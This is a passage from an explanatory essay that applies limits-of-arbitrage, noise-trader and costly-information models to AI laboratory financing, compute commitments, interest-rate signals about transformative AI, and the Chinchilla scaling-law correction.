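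Shleifer and Vishny knew that some hedge funds locked up clients' money for one to three years and that closed-end funds never had to return it. But clients dislike being stuck with a bad manager, and in 1993 American closed-end funds held only $20 billion of shares, compared with $617 billion in ordinary mutual funds. A fund with a long record should also lose fewer clients after a bad year than a new one.

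The money available has also grown, with hedge funds managing a few hundred billion dollars in the late 1990s and several trillion by the mid-2020s. In the example, arbitrageurs who started with 0.4 instead of 0.2 could keep the price at 1 on both dates, and no client would see a loss. Shleifer and Vishny accepted that the world's supply of capital was huge but doubted that it would reach a specialised market in time, because outsiders lack the experience to trade there and the reputation to attract other people's money. That doubt is more reasonable for an obscure new trade than for a well-known one. More capital also helps less if it is all in the same trades and its owners can all withdraw it at once.

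### Why an AI company is harder to drain than a fund

Shleifer and Vishny thought operating firms, which make and sell things, suffer less from withdrawals than arbitrage funds do. A fund's assets are easy to sell, so even its shareholders can ask for their money back. An operating firm's buildings and machines are harder to sell, and only its lenders can demand repayment. They added that investors probably understand a downturn in an industry better than they understand why an arbitrageur has lost money.

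An AI laboratory is an operating firm, so a shareholder who loses faith in it has to sell his shares to someone else, and the company keeps the cash it has already raised. A disappointing training run therefore cannot cause the kind of withdrawal that hurts a hedge fund. It is less clear whether outsiders understand the laboratory's setbacks. They can see its revenue, but they may find a failed training method as hard to judge as a failed bond trade.

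A growing laboratory also needs new money, which protection from withdrawals does not provide. In the example, most of the fall below 0.80 happened because nobody replaced the loss. A laboratory whose backers cannot withdraw their money but will not add more is in the same position as the arbitrageurs when a is 1.

A bigger difference is that when a mispricing widens, clients see a loss just as the trade becomes more profitable, so those who leave miss the gain. A failed training run does not make the next one more profitable, and it usually gives backers a reason to think the method is worse than they had hoped, so they may be right to withhold further money. Shleifer and Vishny's mechanism would apply in AI if funding stopped for a reason unrelated to the technology, such as a delayed data centre or a general fall in share prices.

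Some AI builders hardly depend on outside investors. Shleifer and Vishny contrast clients, who follow past returns, with arbitrageurs who use their own money and can follow expected returns. They say that enough arbitrageurs with independent resources could undo the effect of forced sales. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are the nearest equivalent in AI, because they can pay for chips and data centres with profits from older businesses. But their researchers still answer to executives. Shleifer and Vishny point out that a boss who doubts a subordinate's ability may close the subordinate's position after a loss, before anyone knows whether the subordinate was right, and an executive can cancel a research project in the same way.

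### How laboratories paid for computation in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances in October 2026 when it published its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, while its spending on computation and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. In the first half of 2025, this spending exceeded revenue, so Anthropic could not have continued without outside money.

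Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of this was a change in fair value, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's rising share value had made notes that convert into its shares more expensive on paper. By his reading of the filing, cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion, and Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised.

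Much of the money came from private investors. Particle News reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of about $965 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

Technology companies that sell chips or computing to AI laboratories also invest in them. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested. Amazon paid $5 billion immediately and tied the rest to milestones. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. The remaining investment depends on results, as clients' money does in Shleifer and Vishny's model, but Anthropic knows the conditions in advance and Amazon cannot take back what it has paid.

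Laboratories can also borrow, or have someone else borrow for them. In June 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, described a plan by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to raise roughly $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. At that point, nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed. Unlike shareholders, lenders can demand repayment, so debt brings back the danger that operating firms otherwise avoid.

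Anthropic then went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing had initially raised. The shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion went to the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and the rest went to existing shareholders. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had raised $75 billion in its own listing in June, a total that rose to $85.7 billion after it sold additional shares.

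Christiano's remark about a lack of "smart money" described a limit on very large investment. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he guessed in 2021 that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research. He expected spending to reach something like trillions, much of it in the hope of future profit, and thought that accounting problems and a lack of smart money would keep it from going higher. By the figures in Israel National News, Anthropic alone spent about $14 billion on computation in the first nine months of 2026. That is more than Christiano's estimate of the whole field's yearly research spending in 2021, although it also includes the cost of serving customers.

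Even so, the supply of money is limited, and the companies seem to notice. Sources told Reuters in October, according to The Paypers, that OpenAI was hurrying to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's listing. Prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares cut their estimates of its value from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November.

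Anthropic raised its largest sums after its revenue had multiplied, as one would expect if investors follow past results. Such investors will readily fund more of what already sells, but they may be much slower to fund a promising method that nobody has sold yet. Yudkowsky expects the decisive work to come from projects of that second kind. Anthropic is one very successful company, so its experience cannot show how many of those projects went unfunded.

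### Why a firm that expects high demand buys too little

A laboratory with plenty of investors may still leave slack unused because it fears bankruptcy. It has to reserve computing capacity a year or two in advance and pay for much of it even if customers don't come. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in February.

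Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year and had reached a rate of about $10 billion a year. If that growth continued, the rate would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. But if Amodei ordered $1 trillion a year of computation to start then and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. Growth of fivefold a year instead of tenfold would cause an even larger shortfall, leaving revenue at $250 billion, a quarter of the bill. So Amodei planned for hundreds of billions, even though part of him wondered whether the tenfold growth would continue.

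A firm can be confident of high demand and still order too little computation. Suppose, for example, that a firm has $20 billion in cash and each dollar it spends on computation supports up to two dollars of revenue. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that customers will want $200 billion of its services and a 20 per cent chance that they will want only $40 billion. It can't cancel its order.

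| Order | Profit if demand is high | Profit if demand is low | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $60 billion | −$20 billion | $44 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | −$60 billion | $68 billion |

The larger order is better on average and would meet all of the likely demand. But if demand is low, the firm will owe $60 billion and have $20 billion to pay it with. The largest order that it is sure to survive is:

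safe order = revenue if demand is low + cash

This is $60 billion. If demand turns out to be high, as the firm expected, it will have to turn away $80 billion of business.

Whether the smaller order is the better choice depends on how much the firm's future business is worth. With the larger order, the owners would gain an extra $40 billion if demand were high, which is worth $32 billion on average. If demand were low, they would lose their $20 billion of cash with either order, but with the larger one they would also lose the company. A 20 per cent chance of losing the company outweighs the $32 billion if its future business is worth more than $160 billion. A small firm with little future business might therefore place the larger order, but a laboratory worth $1 trillion has a strong reason not to. The supplier might refuse the larger order anyway, because it would be left with $40 billion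 of unpaid bills if demand were low.

Outside money can raise the limit. If investors promised in advance to put in another $40 billion in the event of low demand, the firm could safely order the full $100 billion. Without that promise, it would have to ask for the money just after a terrible year, as Meriwether did in September 1998.

The shortage in the example doesn't have to last. After a year of high demand, the firm has its original $20 billion plus $60 billion of profit, so its safe order rises to $120 billion, more than it needs. Fear of ruin delays the firm from using the slack by about a year, plus the time it takes to build. Slack would accumulate for longer only if the opportunity kept growing faster than the firm's cash and its worst-case revenue.

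Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing Amodei, found his caution hard to reconcile with his forecasts. Amodei expected AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within about one to three years, and Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computation to run them. Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but unsure how soon it would bring in trillions of dollars. It might take one or two years, or possibly five. He also argued that spending on training has diminishing returns, so a firm that spends $300 billion a year may not be far behind one that spends $1 trillion. Patel replied that the difference would matter if a competitor spent the trillion.

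The industry can expand faster than any one cautious firm. Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this figure was tripling each year, which would bring it to around 300 gigawatts in 2029 if manufacturers and power companies can keep up. At his price of $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, the scale that Christiano guessed in 2021.

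Anthropic soon had the opposite problem from the one Amodei feared. "We tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year," he said in May, in a talk that VentureBeat covered, "and yet we saw 80x." The 80x is an annualised figure for the first quarter, when revenue and usage roughly tripled. Anthropic had planned for growth of about 78 per cent that quarter, so demand ended it at nearly 1.7 times the planned level.

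*Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complaining about increasingly strict usage limits. Anthropic responded by renting all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built. This gave it 220,000 chips within a month and allowed it to double some of the limits. Because a rival was willing to rent out its hardware, the computing shortage eased much sooner than it would have if Anthropic had needed to build a data centre.

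The contract with SpaceX also reduced Anthropic's risk of ruin, because either side can leave with 90 days' notice. InterCapital puts the payments at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion, but if demand collapsed, Anthropic would owe less than $4 billion after giving notice. SpaceX could take the capacity back just as quickly, so Anthropic cannot safely build a long-term plan on it.

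Most of Anthropic's commitments are less flexible. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) draws the $900.9 billion figure from an amended filing of 10 November and reports that $451.6 billion of it falls before the end of 2030. IBTimes UK cites an earlier Reuters report that about 80 per cent of the $518 billion Anthropic then expected to spend over a decade was impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) points out that Anthropic's customers have made no such commitments and can leave at any time.

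A rough version of the safe-order rule shows how much risk Anthropic has accepted. The proceeds of the listing and the private sale, added to thezvi's figure for cash on hand, come to about $236 billion. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion, it would add another $288 billion by the end of 2030. That would cover the $451.6 billion and leave about $73 billion for salaries, sales commissions and all other costs over more than four years. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, Anthropic would be about $71 billion short before paying any salaries.

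Anthropic could then try to rent out the computation it did not need, as SpaceX had done. That would work if Anthropic had lost customers to a rival. If demand had fallen across the industry, the other laboratories would also have spare capacity, and Anthropic would face the problem Shleifer and Vishny describe in forced sales of financial assets, where the best potential buyers are short of money at the same time as the seller.

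## Noise-trader risk: prices that can move further from value

Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs sell at the worst moment because their clients withdraw money. A trader who invests only his own money may still hesitate to bet against a mispricing he can see plainly, because of noise-trader risk: by the time he has to sell, other people's mistakes may have pushed the price further from value. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, showed that this risk can keep a price away from fundamental value even when the asset's payments are certain.

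### Two assets with the same dividend

Their model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend, r, every period, forever. People can always exchange a unit of the safe asset for one unit of goods and back again, so its price stays at 1. The unsafe asset exists in a fixed quantity, and its price depends on what buyers will pay. Its fundamental value is also 1, because it pays the same dividends.

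Every investor lives for two periods. He buys assets when he is young, and when he is old he sells them to the next generation and spends the proceeds. A share n of investors are noise traders, who misjudge next period's price of the unsafe asset by an amount m. When m is positive they are too optimistic. It varies at random from one generation to the next, with an average of M and a standard deviation of s. The other investors know the true odds. Everyone dislikes risk, to a degree γ. The price of the unsafe asset is then:

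price = 1 + n(m − M)/(1 + r) + nM/r − 2γn²s²/(r(1 + r)²)

The 1 is fundamental value. The next term is the effect of the current generation's mood, which raises the price when noise traders are more optimistic than usual. The term nM/r is the effect of noise traders' average mood. It is divided by r, a small number, because later generations will on average make the same mistake, and today's buyers take those future mistakes into account.

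De Long and colleagues call the last term the heart of the model. Investors know what dividends they will receive but not what the next generation will pay for the asset, so they buy only at a discount. Noise traders are the only source of this price risk.

Suppose the dividend is 5 per cent, γ is 1, and half of investors are noise traders, whose mistakes average zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. This year the noise traders are too pessimistic by 0.10.

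| Part of the price | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fundamental value | 1.00 |
| This generation's pessimism | −0.05 |
| Average mistake | 0 |
| Risk of the next generation's mistakes | −0.09 |
| Price | 0.86 |

About two thirds of the gap comes from possible future mistakes, so even in a year when the noise traders are exactly right, the price is only 0.91. But if they overestimated the next price by 0.01 on average, the third term would add 0.10 and the asset would usually sell for slightly more than its value.

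Noise-trader risk is greater when noise traders' mistakes last. If nine tenths of each generation's mistake carried over to the next, the same spread of mistakes would make the price vary seven times as much. A trader who bought at a low price would also expect it to recover only a small part of the way before he had to sell.

De Long and colleagues found a gap in Milton Friedman's argument that irrational traders buy high and sell low, so they lose money and eventually stop affecting prices. Moderately optimistic noise traders hold more of the risky asset than other investors do, and if investors dislike risk enough, the discount on that asset gives the noise traders a higher average return. They may still do badly in the long run, because a few who get very rich can raise the average while most end up poor.

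### Why the trader must be in a hurry

If the unsafe asset's price is 0.91, a trader who lives forever can buy one unit of it, borrow a unit of the safe asset, and sell that for 1. He keeps the difference of 0.09, and the dividends he receives always cover the dividends he owes. Since he never has to close the trade, he doesn't care what anyone later thinks the unsafe asset is worth. In the model, even one such trader would bring the price to 1.

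A trader who has to close the same trade after a year earns only the interest on 0.09, or about 0.005, if the price is still 0.91. If the next generation is as pessimistic as the one in the table, he sells for 0.86, pays 1 to replace the safe asset, and loses about 0.05. He could as easily gain 0.05, but the typical swing is about ten times his average profit, so he will keep the trade small.

Traders with longer but limited lives fall between these cases. De Long and colleagues argue that these traders bet more heavily because dividends make up more of their return and because they can sell in any year when the price recovers. But a young fund manager may behave like someone with two periods to live if a pension fund reviews his results every three years. Noise-trader risk deters him only if mistakes tend to last about as long as he can wait, or longer.

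A fixed date for convergence removes much of the risk. Shares in closed-end funds often sell for less than the investments they represent, and an arbitrageur who bets that the gap will close may see it widen. De Long and colleagues cite evidence that the discount shrinks sharply when a fund announces that it will let shareholders redeem at full value. The fund's investments are the same as before, but arbitrageurs now know when they can redeem their shares at that value.

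### Royal Dutch and Shell

Royal Dutch, a Dutch company, and Shell, a British one, combined their businesses in 1907 but kept separate shares. They agreed to split the cash 60 to 40, so all of Royal Dutch's shares together should have been worth one and a half times all of Shell's. In the early 1980s they were worth about 35 per cent less than that, and by the mid-1990s about 15 per cent more. Until the companies replaced their separate shares with shares in a single company in 2005, an arbitrageur could wait for decades without reaching a date on which the prices had to return to that ratio.

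Froot and Dabora (1998), in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, studied this pair and other "twin" companies with shared cash flows. They found that a twin's relative price tended to rise when the stock market where it traded most heavily rose. Royal Dutch, for example, moved more with the New York market and Shell more with London. News about the shared business should affect both twins alike, so this pattern is consistent with local investors' moods affecting local share prices.

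Froot and Dabora also considered voting rights, currency movements, the timing of dividends and differences in how the parent companies spent money, but none of these explained the pattern. Differences in investors' taxes explained some of it. They acknowledge that the rest could come from local sentiment or from other obstacles that keep rational investors out of one market, such as conflicts between fund managers and their clients. The case is therefore better evidence that a visible price gap can last than that noise traders cause it.

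In 1997, when Royal Dutch was 8 to 10 per cent too expensive relative to Shell, Long-Term Capital Management bet that the gap would narrow. It bought Shell and sold Royal Dutch short, in positions totalling about $2.3 billion. When it had to close the trade in the autumn of 1998, the gap had widened to about 22 per cent. A movement of that size would have cost the fund around $140 million, even though it had correctly identified which share was overpriced.

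### Customers and the next funding round

An AI laboratory with a profitable product resembles the trader who never has to sell, with revenue in place of dividends. If it spends $5 billion on a system that brings in $15 billion from customers, it makes a profit even if investors never recognise what the system is worth. Noise-trader risk is therefore a weak reason to expect such a laboratory to leave slack unused.

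Pessimistic investors can still make growth more expensive. A laboratory that raises $80 billion gives its new shareholders 4 per cent of the company if they value it at $2 trillion, and 6.4 per cent if they value it at $1.25 trillion. At the lower valuation, the existing owners give up a further 2.4 per cent of the company, which is unlikely to stop a project they expect to triple their money. In *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders* (1987), an earlier version of the same work, De Long and colleagues suggested that taking a firm private might raise its value by protecting it from swings in market sentiment. A private laboratory has some of this protection until it needs to raise more money.

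A laboratory without a product is much more exposed. In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf (2017) studied the risk that a start-up can't raise its next round even though its prospects haven't worsened. Investors usually fund an uncertain project in stages so that they can stop if early results are bad. If the first investors expect nobody to fund the second stage, they won't fund the first. A good project may therefore go without money because each investor expects the others to stay away.

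The danger is greatest for unusual ideas. In a hypothetical example, two projects each need $1 billion to find out whether a method works and another $2 billion to build the system. One has a 50 per cent chance of producing a system worth $7 billion, and the other has a 10 per cent chance of producing one worth $20 billion.

| Funding | Average profit, likely project | Average profit, long shot |
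|---|---|---|
| In stages, with the second round certain if the method works | $1.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| In stages, with a 50% chance that nobody funds the second round | $0.25 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| All $3 billion at the start, spent whatever the early results | $0.5 billion | −$1.0 billion |

If investors fear that money will be scarce next year, they can protect the likely project by funding it in full now. That doesn't work for the long shot, because most of its value comes from being able to stop after spending $1 billion. The long shot therefore gets no money, although it would have been worth funding in calmer times.

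In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found a pattern consistent with this. Start-ups that first received venture capital in busy markets were less likely to go public, but those that did had higher valuations at IPO. Investors seem to have funded more ideas in busy markets, and riskier ones.

The case for gradual progress is therefore stronger for established methods, which a laboratory can fund out of revenue, than for new ones. A small team with an untested method would depend on investors' mood for several years, so even visible slack could remain unused. However, any large laboratory with spare cash could take up the idea.

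### Betting on AI through interest rates

People who act on their expectations about AI by trading instead of building depend on other traders' beliefs. The most ambitious argument about those beliefs concerns government bonds. In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real (after-inflation) interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon. They used "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

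They began with a standard rule in economics:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

Impatience includes a preference for having things now and the chance of dying before one can spend one's savings. θ measures how much people want to smooth their spending over time. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be far richer in ten years or expect AI to kill them. Borrowers must then offer them a higher rate, so both hopes and fears about AI should raise interest rates. If impatience is 1 per cent, θ is 1 and growth is certain, an increase in growth from 2 to 30 per cent a year raises the real rate from 3 to 31 per cent.

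At the end of 2022, the American 30-year real rate was 1.6 per cent. Chow and colleagues calculated what it would be if investors shared Cotra's forecasts, which they modelled as a 2 per cent yearly chance of transformative AI until 2030, rising to 4 per cent later. They assumed that such AI would cause human extinction with a probability of 15 per cent and otherwise raise growth to 30 per cent. Their model gave a rate of 5.9 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent without transformative AI. The difference of about three percentage points is more useful than the rate itself, because the model's rate is too high even without AI. A 50 per cent chance of transformative AI within ten years would have added 6.5 points.

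Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably a long way off or the bond market was badly wrong. Someone who believed the second could short long-term bonds, because bond prices fall when rates rise. For a bond fund with a duration of 20 years, each percentage-point rise in rates cuts the price by roughly 20 per cent, so a three-point rise would cut it by about 60 per cent. They estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in the Treasury market alone.

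Critics replied that this money might come too late or never. The short seller profits before AI arrives only if other investors come to agree with him. If they do so a year before AI transforms the world, he may have waited fifteen years for one year of wealth. He gets nothing if AI kills everyone first, and he has little use for his winnings if it makes everyone rich. An investor who foresees this might save less and spend more, but tens of millions of people would have to do the same to move interest rates. Rates could therefore stay low even if some well-informed investors expected AI soon.

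The wait could also be expensive. De Long and colleagues' patient buyer collects dividends until the price recovers, whereas a short seller has to pay the interest on the bonds he borrowed, offset only by the return on his sale proceeds. Rates also move for reasons unrelated to AI. The 30-year real rate rose by about two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. A fall of the same size would cost someone short the 20-year fund roughly 40 per cent.

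Chow and colleagues acknowledged that the trade was risky and that an overnight catastrophe would leave the market no time to correct. But they argued that to reject the bet on those grounds, a trader would have to believe both that takeoff will be extremely fast and that financial markets are poor at anticipating events. In later replies they added that every bet against a market price depends on other people eventually changing their minds. They also doubted that investors had overlooked AI, since Masayoshi Son of SoftBank had raised $100 billion for a fund based on his expectation of superintelligence by 2047.

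Their second answer doesn't depend on the market correcting itself. A person who thinks rates are too low can borrow and spend the money now. Suppose he sees a 50 per cent chance that humanity will be extinct in a year. If he borrows $10 at a real rate of zero, he expects to repay $5 on average, so borrowing is attractive at any rate below 100 per cent. This gives him a sound reason to borrow, but it doesn't explain how a few such people would move the price of a bond that millions of others want to hold.

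The bet's payoff depends largely on how long money still matters after market prices adjust. Traders would have some years to profit and spend in Christiano's slow takeoff, but might have only a few days in the takeoff Yudkowsky fears. People who expect gradual progress therefore have more reason to treat low interest rates as evidence about when AI will come.

Even they need the rule to be right about how growth affects rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". This matters partly because of how the gains might be distributed. Chow and colleagues had considered whether only a small elite would benefit, and answered that wealthy investors have more influence on asset prices and that growth of 30 per cent would have to benefit nearly everyone.

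Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca suggest that the result depends on such details. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that households that are richer when AI arrives will control more of the automated labour. Competition for that wealth raises interest rates substantially before AI arrives. In his newer model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the interest rate on safe assets instead falls to nearly zero, even though growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent. If economists can't agree on whether the prospect of AI should raise or lower rates, a low rate is weak evidence of when investors expect it.

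### Bond yields when new models come out

Another approach is to look at how bond yields change around AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compares yields 15 trading days before and after each of 15 model releases in 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. Most of the median yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points.

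To check whether the change in yields around the releases was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. For 30-year Treasury bonds, about 4 per cent of the random sets produced a median change as extreme as the real one. Yields fell unusually often around the releases, but the size of their moves was not unusual. When they used the 2024 releases alone, the evidence was much weaker.

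In July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi extended the study to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, leaving out DeepSeek. The average declines again exceeded 0.1 points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. They were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier rather than later.

This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' rule implies for good news about AI. In a similar model, Andrews and Farboodi found that, to explain this result, the average release would have had to lower expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. They also discuss explanations in which growth expectations rise. AI might enrich shareholders at the expense of the households whose saving determines bond prices,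 or give wealthy savers more money to put into safe assets. It might also improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Their data cannot distinguish among these explanations.

The effect is large enough to warrant caution. If each of 30 releases had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 points, the total decline would be 3 points, as large as the rise Chow and colleagues expected from short timelines. But long-term Treasury yields rose over those three years. Either the declines faded after the six weeks the study measured, or much stronger forces pushed yields up, or some of the pattern is coincidence. Still, the results are evidence against the view that nobody in the bond market thinks about AI.

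If the bond market underestimated AI, a laboratory that wants to build could benefit from the low interest rate. It could borrow, buy chips and repay its lenders out of revenue without waiting for the market to correct the error, while a short seller might wait decades to profit from it. The lower rate would make AI slack cheaper to use in the meantime. On the $36 billion of debt in the proposed Apollo and Blackstone deal, a rate three percentage points lower would save about $1.1 billion a year.

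## Costly information: someone must be paid to find the slack

The well-informed traders in De Long and colleagues' model get their knowledge for free. In practice somebody has to read the accounts, visit the factory or test the method. Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) showed that the cost of this work is enough to stop prices from reflecting everything people could know.

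### Why a perfect price would destroy itself

A share's price cannot keep reflecting everything that research could reveal about the company. If it did, anyone could get the benefit of the research by looking at the price, and the analysts who had paid for it would earn no more from trading than people who had paid nothing. They would stop doing research. But the price would then reflect no research, and the first person to do some could make a profit, so that situation could not last either.

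Grossman and Stiglitz's way out is that prices reveal some of what informed traders know but not all of it. In their model, a risky asset pays:

u = θ + ε

A trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. All traders start alike, and each decides whether to pay. Those who don't pay see only the price, but they know from long experience how payoffs tend to vary with prices.

A high price may mean that informed traders have good news about θ. It may also mean that few shares happen to be for sale, because the supply, x, varies at random and uninformed traders cannot observe it. This random supply is the noise in the model. What the price tells an uninformed trader is equivalent to:

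θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − average x)

Here a is the traders' risk aversion, σ² is the variance of ε, and λ is the share of traders who are informed. As λ rises, the second part shrinks and the price becomes a better guide to θ.

Traders keep switching to research as long as it leaves them better off. Each one who switches makes it less attractive for the next, because the price now gives more away and there are fewer uninformed people to trade with. The switching stops when both groups do equally well after the informed have paid c. Let ρ² be the squared correlation between the price and θ, which is 1 if the price reveals θ completely and 0 if it reveals nothing. Let n be the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. When some traders are informed and others are not, Grossman and Stiglitz's equations give:

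1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

The left side is the part of θ that the price does not reveal. It grows with the cost of information and with risk aversion, and it shrinks when research can explain more of the payoff.

For example, suppose θ and ε each have a standard deviation of $1, so n is 1. Suppose also that a is 1, the safe asset pays no interest, and the supply per trader has a standard deviation of 0.1 shares.

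| Cost of learning θ | Share of traders who pay | ρ² | Typical error of someone who infers θ from the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | 48% | 0.96 | $0.20 |
| $0.20 | 10% | 0.51 | $0.70 |
| $0.35 or more | 0% | 0 | $1.00 |

In the cheap case, traders leave an error of 20 cents alone even though it costs only 2 cents to find, because risk limits how much a trader will stake on what he learns. Knowing θ leads him to change his holding by about a fifth of a share, which earns him about 4 cents on average. About half of that compensates him for the extra risk, and the other 2 cents pay for the research. The remaining mispricing is therefore a return to research, and a person who hasn't done the research can't collect it, because he doesn't know whether the price is too high or too low.

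If the supply varied twice as much in this model, the informed share would double, to 97 per cent in the cheap case and 20 per cent in the expensive one, and the price would be exactly as informative as before. The extra noise would raise informed traders' profits and attract just enough more of them to cancel its effect. As noise decreases, the informed share falls towards zero. With no noise, the paradox returns and the market has no stable outcome, provided that information is cheap enough for someone to want it when nobody else has it.

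Grossman and Stiglitz wanted to redefine market efficiency rather than abolish it. Their result is consistent with defining an efficient market as one where no known trade beats the market after costs, as long as those costs include research. *There's More Than One Efficient Market Paradox*, an essay in the finance and technology newsletter The Diff, makes the same point about people's time. Spending a fortune to find the last penny of mispricing would waste money, even though it would make the price perfect.

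### A published rule about training that was wrong

An AI laboratory spends money on experiments to get information. It may try a method on small models before using it on a large one, or vary one part of the design at a time. Sometimes the experiments show that the whole field has been training models badly.

The clearest example concerns the size of language models. A model has parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the computation needed for training is approximately:

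C = 6 × N × D

A laboratory with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a developer with ten times as much computation make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Other developers also put most of their extra computation into making models larger.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that the rule was wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the computation, a model should be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. The team listed five of the largest models of the time and then trained its own, Chinchilla.

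| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

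Hoffmann and colleagues traced the error partly to how Kaplan and colleagues scheduled the size of training steps. Training changes a model's parameters in steps that shrink over time, and a model does best if the steps are small by the time its text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and treated measurements taken partway through training as results for shorter runs. The steps were still large then, so the shorter runs looked worse than they would have with their own schedules. Small budgets therefore seemed to need more text than they did, and the need for text seemed to grow slowly as budgets rose. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues used, and many had fewer than 100 million parameters.

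### What it cost to find out

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked out the best result for each amount of computation. They also fixed nine amounts of computation and varied the size of the model within each. Finally, they fitted a formula to the results of both sets of runs:

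L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. E is the part that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the losses from having too few parameters (N) and too little training text (D). If α and β are nearly equal, increasing N and D at nearly the same rate lowers the loss with the least compute.

The optimal model size grows in proportion to computation raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on which of the three methods is used. These exponents are close, but small differences matter when extrapolating far enough. For Gopher's computing budget, the fitted formula gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, well below the 70 billion that the team chose for Chinchilla.

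The largest of the fixed-budget runs used about 1/190 of the computation used to train Gopher, so a hundred runs that size would have used about half as much as Gopher. The final check, training Chinchilla, took as much computation as Gopher.

Chinchilla beat Gopher and the other large models it was compared with across a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering many academic subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so each token it produced took about a quarter of the computation. DeepMind got both gains without new chips or a larger training budget.

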